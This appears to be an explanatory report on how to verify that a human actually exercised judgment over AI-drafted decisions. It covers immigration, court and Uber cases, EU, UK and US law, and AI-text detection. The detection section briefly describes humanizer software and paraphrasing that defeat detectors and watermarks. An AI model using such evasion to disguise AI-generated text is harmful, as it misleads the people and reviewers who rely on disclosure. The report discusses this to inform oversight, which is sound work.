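# Can Anyone Verify That a Human Exercised Independent Judgment over AI-Drafted Reasoning?

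## What it means to exercise independent judgment over a draft, and what could show it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person reviews what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. Many laws and workplace policies call for *meaningful* human oversight, in which the reviewer has the authority, competence, time and information to review the output properly, and does so. A doctor, police officer, insurer or judge may now receive AI-drafted reasoning, which is a finished text, written by an AI system, that gives reasons for a conclusion. They may adopt, edit or reject it. Professional use of AI is already common. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool.

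When someone objects to such a decision, the institution usually answers that a human made it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models in *LAAF* and found that writers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. They distinguish substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, though both end in the same signature.

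A Canadian case shows the difficulty. In February 2026 the immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) recounts that the stated ground was a mismatch between her duties and the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, work she had never done or mentioned in her application. According to a notice in the letter, generative AI had assisted the review and a human officer had verified everything it generated. Her lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and believed it matched his client, and IRCC reopened the file. IRCC's official position, set out in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, is that officers make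 every refusal "after thorough review" and may not use generative AI tools to support decisions on applications.

Adé could contest the claim of review because the mistake was obvious. Suppose instead that an officer signs a two-page AI-drafted refusal without changing a word, and its facts are right and its reasons sensible. A year later, the applicant's lawyer asks whether the officer decided anything. The document would look the same whether the officer had spent an hour with the file or ten seconds.

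A litigant in Nevada raised a similar question in federal court. He alleged that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought", and that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit in August 2026 because judicial immunity would protect the judge even if the allegation were true. The court therefore did not have to determine how the judge had produced the ruling. The litigant could still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

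### Authorship, adoption and correction

The claim that "a human decided" can mean at least three things. One is that the signer wrote the reasons. Quebec's courts took this view when they barred judges from using AI to draft reasons, after a judge's AI-written decision turned out to contain fake case law (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). According to Williams, New York's court advisers let judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Authorship is also a poor guide to how carefully a text was reviewed, because people can review an AI-written passage with care and leave their own errors unchecked. For this reason, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a labelling scheme that records how a text was produced separately from how it was checked.

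A weaker claim is that the signer adopted the reasons, meaning that they read them, considered them and made them their own. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) has a label for this, which covers AI-led analysis that a human reviewer has "independently checked, adopted, and owned". Similarly, under New York's model rule for court filings, a signature certifies that the filer carefully reviewed any AI-assisted text. Williams points out that signing makes the filer responsible for the filing but leaves open whether relying on the tool was sound. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, but a lawyer still filed invented material.

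Adoption is also a state of mind, and a person can sincerely adopt a draft after a review that missed its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong with no obvious sign of a fault. The researchers recorded gaze, physiological signals and interaction logs, and asked participants for their own accounts. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of it. Many could have honestly said that they had considered the output and adopted it.

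A reviewer's independent judgment protects the person affected by a decision only if the reviewer would probably have corrected the draft had it been materially wrong. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when it looks supervised but the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for such judgment.

Correction is the most testable of the three claims because it concerns what people do. Williams uses two rates, how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Anyone who can give a reviewer incorrect drafts can measure the second rate. No comparable procedure shows whether a person considered a text. Two well-known habits make the difference between adopting a draft and correcting it larger than reviewers expect. Anchoring pulls a person's later judgment toward the first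 answer they saw, and automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) surveys research in which training and confidence scores reduced such over-reliance only inconsistently.

But correction is also counterfactual. The draft that the officer signed was right, so no record of the case can show what the officer would have done with a wrong one. Researchers who measure time savings face the same obstacle. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that if workers do each task only once, either with an AI tool or without it, a randomized study can identify the average saving but never the saving on any single task. Similarly, someone checking human review can measure a reviewer's catch rate but can't establish what the reviewer would have done if the draft in a particular file had been wrong.

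A single case tells us a little more when the draft was wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed non-existent cases nor the trial court had caught them. The trial court relied on them in its order, which the appeal court vacated. But careful reviewers also miss errors, so one miss does not show that a reviewer merely rubber-stamped the draft. A miss should count for more when a careful reviewer would have been less likely to make it. Failing to notice that an immunologist has become an electrician is therefore stronger evidence of poor review than overlooking a plausible but fictitious citation.

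### Weighing the evidence

A checker can weigh a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the review was real divided by its probability if the review was not. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the review was real, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds. The checker multiplies the prior odds that the review was real by this ratio to get the updated odds.

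Suppose an AI system's drafts are materially wrong in 5% of cases, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those errors. The careful reviewer then overrides 4% of all drafts and approves 96%, while a rubber-stamper approves everything. The likelihood ratio for a single approval, comparing careful review with rubber-stamping, is therefore 0.96. A checker who was 50% confident that the review was careful would drop to 49% after seeing one approval. Taken alone, the officer's unchanged refusal is almost no evidence of whether the officer reviewed the draft carefully.

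A hundred approvals in a row, however, are strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A careful reviewer would produce such a run with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, about 1.7%, while a rubber-stamper is certain to produce it, so the run is 59 times more probable under rubber-stamping. The checker who began at even odds would now put the probability that the officer was careful below 2%, and someone who began at 90% would put it at about 13%. Even for a run of 74 approvals, the probability under careful review is below 5%. This is evidence about the officer's habits, from which the checker must still infer what probably happened with the disputed file.

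The calculation assumes that the checker knows the AI's error rate, that cases are independent, and that careful reviewers never override a correct draft. The error rate matters most. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, a careful reviewer overrides 0.8% of all drafts and has about a 45% chance of approving a hundred in a row. Such a run is then only weak evidence of careless review, though it looked damning at the higher error rate. Kasneci and Kasneci point out more generally that a high share of drafts approved unchanged may reflect either a strong model or ceremonial review. As models improve, approval records therefore become weaker evidence about the reviewers.

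Often nobody knows the error rate. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why it is hard to establish for open-ended prose. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a written assessment can contain only true statements and still mislead because it omits one piece of evidence or leans too heavily on another, and people may disagree about whether it does. Williams finds that no body of evidence on task-by-task error rates exists for legal work, although the New York rules presuppose one.

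The cases are not independent when errors come in batches, for example after a software update. Suppose the hundred cases fall into ten batches of ten, the drafts in each batch are all right or all wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who spots the fault once spots it throughout the batch. The hundred cases then amount to only ten independent trials, and a careful reviewer approves everything with probability 0.96¹⁰, about 66%.

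Reviewers can also override correct drafts by mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, and in any such task an observer can raise false alarms as well as miss signals. If careful reviewers also reject 2% of correct drafts, they override 5.9% of all drafts, and the chance that they approve a hundred in a row falls to about 0.2%. But an override becomes weaker evidence of judgment. In the simple version, a single override rules out a rubber-stamper, who never makes any, whereas in an office a person can send back the occasional draft for show. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accordingly warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either, and asks for qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

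### Time saved against real review

Institutions mostly buy these systems to save staff time, and review takes staff time, which is a reason to doubt a claim of real review even before looking at any record. Relins and Birks, writing about policing, argue that institutions using general-purpose AI (models that will attempt any task a user can describe in words) cannot both save staff time and carry out real review.

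Relins and Birks start with older, narrow tools, which developers train for one task, test for accuracy, and design to return a score or a category. An officer who receives a risk score adds information unavailable to the tool, weighs the tool's known weaknesses, and decides, without checking the computation. Because the tool and the officer do different jobs, the officer's job can be real while the tool still saves work. A general-purpose model that summarizes a case file or writes an assessment does the analysis that the officer would otherwise have done. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the draft was unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the labour the system was supposed to remove. Relins and Birks conclude that the promised automation is achievable only to the extent that oversight relaxes.

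*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) reaches a similar result for lawyers, arguing that because their duties to the court oblige them to verify whatever AI gives them, the net value of using it is often negligible. Checking work can even take more effort than producing it. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing one, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, while a person who wrote the code already understands it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating as falling while the cost of verifying rises, and predicts that the gap will push organisations to use AI without verifying its output.

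Lijo's model of checking shows how a reasonable person could come to approve drafts without checking them. A reviewer searches for an error that takes κ minutes to find on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, and if it gets through, whoever deals with it later loses c minutes. To minimize the expected total time, the reviewer should check only if the probability of an error exceeds κ/(c − R). With Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. At the 5% error rate used above, the reviewer should check for about nine minutes, which would catch some 83% of errors, much like the careful reviewer in the example. A reviewer who believes that the error rate is 0.5% should not check at all. Neither should a reviewer who assumes the 5% rate but counts only their own time, if a missed error would take up less than 110 minutes of it. A rubber-stamper may therefore have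 too much faith in the tool, or no reason to care about errors that other people have to deal with.

### Where checking is cheaper

Relins and Birks overstate their case in one respect, because a reviewer does not always need the whole correct analysis to find a mistake. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where checking the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid is much quicker than searching for the solution. *The Future of Facts* (2026) takes a similar example from cognitive science, where picking a name out of a list is usually easier than remembering it unprompted.

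There is also evidence from office work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, analyses a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's output and does the job personally if the output is not good enough. It found potential savings of time and money. By Lijo's reading of the same research, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made experts 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, and review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6 times, because review took a little over a quarter of the time needed to do the job. A better model can bring the speedup closer to that cap but cannot raise the cap while experts spend that long on every output. These figures support the reply to Relins and Birks, but they measure how long experts took to reach a verdict, not whether the verdict was right.

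Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that checking can be harder when a question has many acceptable answers, because producing one of them is easy, while a checker has to tell the barely acceptable from the barely wrong. Questions that call for a reasoned decision are usually of this type. For documents, the most useful distinction is Williams's, between errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer can check for errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misquoted source, by comparing the text with the record. Finding errors of omission, such as a missing controlling authority or material fact, requires redoing the work, because they leave no trace in the text.

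Legal rules also differ in how far software can check their application. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes software that can prove a result follows from formalized rules. For open-textured questions, on which reasonable lawyers differ, the same software can confirm only that the analysis addresses every required factor in the right order. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) predicts that better evaluation tools will lower verification costs in general, but not where the difficulty lies in the judgment itself, as in clinical, legal, audit and fiduciary work.

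In practice most jobs mix the two kinds of task. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique of Yuvaraj, objects that the paradox lacks new empirical support and that lawyers look for gains on particular parts of a file. Williams likewise lists, among a lawyer's options, splitting the task and using the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and its output is easy to verify. Splitting the task works well for figures, dates, quotations and rule-based eligibility, but it helps less with weighing evidence, the part people have in mind when they insist that a human decide.

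The two Canadian files, one real and one imagined, differ in how much review it would take to catch an error. An officer could have compared Adé's supposed duties with her application in a minute or so, so the time that real review takes does not explain why nobody did. Every stated fact in the two-page refusal is correct, but the draft could still leave out a supporting letter or give too much weight to a gap in employment. The officer would have to read the file to find either error. If the department's time savings come from officers no longer reading files, it has also given up its means of catching those errors.

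## Which legal standard applies and who has to prove it

A single approval of an unchanged draft is such weak evidence that the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The checker should therefore first work out which law applies. Under some laws, the issue is whether a person took a real part in the decision. Under others, it is whether reviewers had the means to oversee the system, or whether a particular professional used their own judgment. The laws also differ in who has to produce the evidence.

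### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

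Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an obvious way to avoid it is to have somebody sign. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that European regulators' guidelines try to prevent this by requiring more than symbolic involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores. It kept the weighting secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

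The Court held that the score could be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, Article 22 covers the scoring, even if a loan officer takes the final step.

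The Court reasoned that organisations could otherwise avoid Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision. It also reasoned that the applicant would get no explanation, because the bank generally could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it if the decision was the bank's.

It is less clear whether the ruling extends to AI-drafted reasoning. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. A draft refusal that officers nearly always sign seems to play the same part as a low credit score. But the CJEU tied its reasoning to a three-party arrangement. A department that runs its own drafting tool controls both the tool and the decision,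 so an applicant at least knows whom to ask. That mostly removes the worry about missing information, but not the worry about avoidance.

The German court in effect found that scores and outcomes agreed at a very high rate, which, like a long run of approvals, is ambiguous evidence of whether a human exercised independent judgment. Article 5(2) of the GDPR suggests that the burden of proof falls on the organisation, which must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. The CJEU repeated this duty in SCHUFA and described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. But civil courts have their own rules of evidence, and a group of Dutch cases shows how they can apply the burden in practice.

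### Why Uber's human reviewers did not count

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber replied that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud.

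The lower court had accepted this account of human review. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, the appeal court overturned that finding and concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". For three of the drivers, Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The trade site TaxiPoint reports that Uber also had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the risk team worked from Kraków. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a deactivation permanent.

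All the evidence Uber offered about those three drivers described a procedure. The protocols would have read the same whether the employees followed them conscientiously or clicked through each case, so they are almost no evidence of which happened.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court considered it enough to make actual human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it happened in the particular case and the driver was there to confirm or deny it. It does not by itself show independent judgment, since an interviewer can hear a driver out and then do whatever the software recommended. The court was looking for a person's real involvement, which is easier to prove than whether that person would have corrected a wrong result.

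The burden of proof was in dispute. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that, after the first-instance rulings in 2021, drivers' groups complained that the court had made drivers show they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency. That is roughly the ordinary Dutch rule that a party relying on certain facts must prove them. But Uber lost on appeal largely because of what it had failed to explain. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, raise the question of whether the court had partly reversed the burden of proof.

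It may not have needed to, because Dutch courts treat a fact as established when the other side does not dispute it in enough detail. BDK Advokati describe the court's finding on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, in those terms. Only Uber knew what its risk team had done, so once the drivers had made a credible claim, a general description of the process was not a sufficient answer.

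Metikoš identifies another difficulty for objectors. The Amsterdam court held that people have a right to meaningful information about how an algorithm reached a decision only if the decision was solely automated. A driver may need that information to show that the human review was only a formality, but can demand it only if the review was a formality. Austria's regulator read the right more broadly in 2020, granting a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes.

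The drivers won most of what they asked for in the linked cases, which covered how the companies' algorithms matched drivers with passengers, set fares and scored drivers for fraud. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, and required them to explain which factors the algorithms considered and their relative weight. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

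A regulator can make the same challenge without waiting for drivers to sue. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities, describes the largest example. The Dutch authority investigated after 171 French drivers complained about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

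Uber has appealed. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. If Uber's employees kept records in the individual files, those records could settle the dispute over permanent deactivations. In 2025, the same regulator issued draft guidance under which organisations that use human reviewers must give them real authority to overrule the system (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

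### The UK test and the EU AI Act

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This resembles the CJEU's concern with how strongly a lender draws on a score. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit, confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

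Failing this test has milder consequences for a UK organisation than failing the EU one. UK law now permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK insurer or employer may therefore have less reason to exaggerate its human review, at least for decisions that don't use sensitive data.

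The ICO toolkit is more detailed than the Act about reviewers and record-keeping. It recommends that reviewers have suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload, and enough independence to challenge decisions. Organisations should log each override and the reasons for it, as well as the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. They can also use "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

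An organisation that records reasons only for overrides may end up with fewer overrides. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that when disagreeing with a system takes more justification than agreeing, a tool meant to support decisions can start making them unnoticed. A busy reviewer who must write a paragraph to reject a draft but only click to accept it has a reason to accept. The ICO's wider log reduces this imbalance if the organisation actually requires reasons for approvals too.

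Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 27, some organisations must also describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights assessment before they start using the system.

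These articles concern whether reviewers are able to do the job, so an organisation could satisfy all of them on the day it switches a system on, before anyone has reviewed anything. The Act does require organisations to keep the system's automatic logs, but generally only for at least six months, so a lawyer who asks about a refusal a year later may find them gone.

The Act also exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they only perform a preparatory task for a listed use and don't profile people. A company might say that its drafting tool meets this description. The CJEU rejected a similar argument for excluding credit scores from Article 22 of the GDPR, so an AI drafting tool could conceivably be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules while its output still counted as a decision under the GDPR.

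Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 and most other high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore has to check which date governed the decision.

### What the EU's own checklist would prove

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a presumption of automation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and apply effective oversight. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so the presumption does not shift the burden of proof in court. It is still a sensible working rule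 for a checker, and close in spirit to the SCHUFA ruling.

The paper also recommends outside audits of how much staff rely on the system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but says it raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment was. It suggests that auditors consider whether reviewers should record their own view before seeing the system's.

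In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) followed the paper with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions rather than a formal test of compliance. The checklist is detailed enough to show how much of what organisations document concerns the capacity to review rather than the review itself.

Most items concern capacity. They include:

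- written roles and escalation procedures
- training on automation bias and known failures
- expertise in the relevant field
- explicit authority to override a decision or halt the system
- a maximum workload for each shift and breaks after demanding decisions
- plain-language explanations and confidence scores
- override buttons that are easy to reach.

A claim of careful review is hard to believe if these are missing, but a reviewer could still have signed without reading even if they are all present. They can also exist only on paper. The EDPS describes a Polish employment service whose advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from using that authority.

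Fewer of the checklist's items would leave evidence of what reviewers did. These include decision logs and audit trails, a record and analysis of every override, regular audits of a sample of decisions (10%, for example), and independent review of high-stakes decisions by at least two people. Two separately recorded assessments are much stronger evidence than a second signature, provided neither reviewer knew the other's answer. Another item is to measure operators' average reaction time, which can expose impossibly quick reviews but is weak evidence about any one file.

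A few items are tests of the reviewers. Organisations should periodically check how staff decide without the system's help, and should introduce simulated anomalies and record how accurately and quickly staff respond. The results are direct evidence of whether a reviewer tends to catch errors, but not of how the reviewer handled the disputed file.

The EDPS wants clear evidence that every decision is traceable to its grounds and justification. This works less well for AI-drafted reasoning than for risk scores. When a system produces only a score, somebody has to write the grounds, and doing so may make a reviewer think. An AI-drafted refusal already includes its grounds, so an organisation could provide this evidence for every file without a reviewer adding a word.

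### American laws on denying care

Two US states require more of the reviewer than the European rules do, though only for health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

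Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The ban on relying "solely" would be easy to satisfy on its own, since a director who glanced at one test result would no longer be relying only on the draft. The requirement of independent judgment is much harder to meet, because it comes close to requiring that the director would have corrected a wrong draft.

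Neither statute specifies what record would show that the clinician used that judgment, and neither reverses the usual burden of proof. A patient or regulator alleging a breach would ordinarily have to prove it, mostly from documents that the insurer holds. Time records might show that a doctor had too little time to read the file, but a patient would first have to obtain them.

### Who carries the burden

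| Law | What is at issue | Who has to prove it | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether a person with authority took a real part, and how strongly the decision drew on the system's output | Mainly the organisation, though an objector in a Dutch civil court must first make a credible claim | Evidence from the particular case, such as an interview or the reviewer's own assessment |
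| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Mainly the organisation, which has a similar duty to demonstrate compliance | A log of the considerations behind each decision, approvals included |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the system allows oversight and competent people have the job | The developer for the design, the user organisation for the staffing | Technical documents, training records and written authority to override |
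| California SB 1120 and Arizona HB 2175 | Whether a qualified clinician made the medical judgment | Ordinarily the patient or regulator alleging a breach | A clinician's note tying the denial to the patient's own history, with records of which files the clinician opened |

Suppose the two-page refusal from the earlier example had come from a Dutch immigration office. After the Uber ruling, a copy of the office's review policy would probably not be enough, and the office would do better to produce the officer's own notes on the file. A patient in Arizona with an equally polished denial would start with only the letter. Arizona's law does help the patient in one way, because it covers recommendations from any source, human or machine. The Dutch applicant would also need grounds to believe that software produced the refusal, since Article 22 does not apply to a decision that an officer reached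 and wrote unaided.

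## Finding out whether AI drafted the text

An applicant who suspects that software wrote a refusal may have only the letter as evidence. Tools for detecting AI writing have improved greatly since 2024, and the best now very rarely mistake ordinary human English for AI text. How far a result can be trusted still depends on the kind of document, who edited it, and how common AI drafting is in the office that sent it.

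### How the methods work

The oldest method measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and choosing mostly from the more likely ones. A detector uses a model to compute the probability of each word in a finished text, p₁ to pₙ. The text's perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, according to the detector's model. AI text tends to have low perplexity because a similar model generated it by favoring probable words.

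Text on some subjects is hard to predict no matter who writes it, so a tool called Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are under another model. A low ratio means the text is more predictable than expected for its subject. But formulaic human prose can also score low. A refusal letter built from standard paragraphs is very predictable, and so is the English of someone who learned it late and keeps to common words.

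Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from AI text using examples. Developers collect human texts, often from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and generate AI texts to go with them. They train a model to score how likely a text is to be AI-written, then set the threshold for flagging a text by checking how many known human texts would score above it. Pangram, a commercial detector that appears in most recent studies, is a trained classifier.

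A general-purpose model can now do the same job without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked 72 models who had written a document's prose and who had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, was right 94% of the time. These models also support their verdicts with quoted passages that a lawyer could examine, but their reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models existed. When it made this argument about AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

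A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the AI company adds to text as the model writes it. In one well-known scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into two halves, "green" and "red", before each new word. The model then slightly favours green words where several words would fit. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can recompute the splits and count the green words. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million passages.

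Watermark detection works only if the company that built the model inserted a watermark and someone with the key runs the test. Paraphrasing the text with another model can remove the watermark, and stock phrases with only one natural wording can't carry one. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. According to ComplexDiscovery, transparency duties under Article 50 and a Californian law took effect on 2 August 2026, with further compliance dates up to 2028. Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An organisation can therefore omit the label by claiming that a person reviewed the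 text, which is the claim a checker would want to test.

### How accurate the detectors are

Detectors have had their best results on unedited English prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI text. One of them, Pangram, flagged almost none of the human texts and missed almost none of the AI texts. It also remained largely accurate on passages under 50 words, where the other detectors' performance varied from case to case.

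Desai and colleagues found much the same on a corpus of 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents by human writers, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Pangram's actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's developer, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, had already reported a similar result.

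The results in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) show that detectors are unreliable on text that software has altered. This is narrower than the claim, made in the paper and by some other researchers, that detection doesn't work. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original human-written research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After light AI editing of the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to evade detection.

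Pangram did much better in other tests against humanizers. Jabarian and Imas found it robust to them, and *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that humanizers and similar attacks cut its detection rate by an average of only 4.9 percentage points. Much of the difference is probably due to which humanizers were tested. A checker can reasonably expect to catch someone who pastes in AI text and signs it, but should not count on catching someone who works to disguise it.

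Detectors are also less accurate on less ordinary text. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDFs. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detection in Kazakh, where one freely available detector flagged 81% of the human-written passages and tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a multilingual benchmark on which Binoculars caught just 15% of non-English AI text.

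Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites 2023 Stanford research in which detectors disproportionately flagged non-native speakers' English as AI-written. Current tools may treat these writers differently, but an accused officer who learned English as an adult should still ask for a false positive rate measured on similar people.

### Text that people and AI both worked on

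Much office writing is partly human and partly AI, so whether it should be classified as AI text depends on the definition. Desai and colleagues used benchmarks that count human writing as AI prose once it has passed through a language model, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the amount of AI editing exceeds a threshold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some definitions.

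Several tools try to estimate how much AI contributed instead of giving a yes or no. Desai and colleagues asked each model to estimate AI's share of the prose, from 0 to 1, and classified a text as AI if the estimate was 0.5 or higher. On texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or reworked the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 81% of the time, compared with 48% for ProseLens, a trained classifier.

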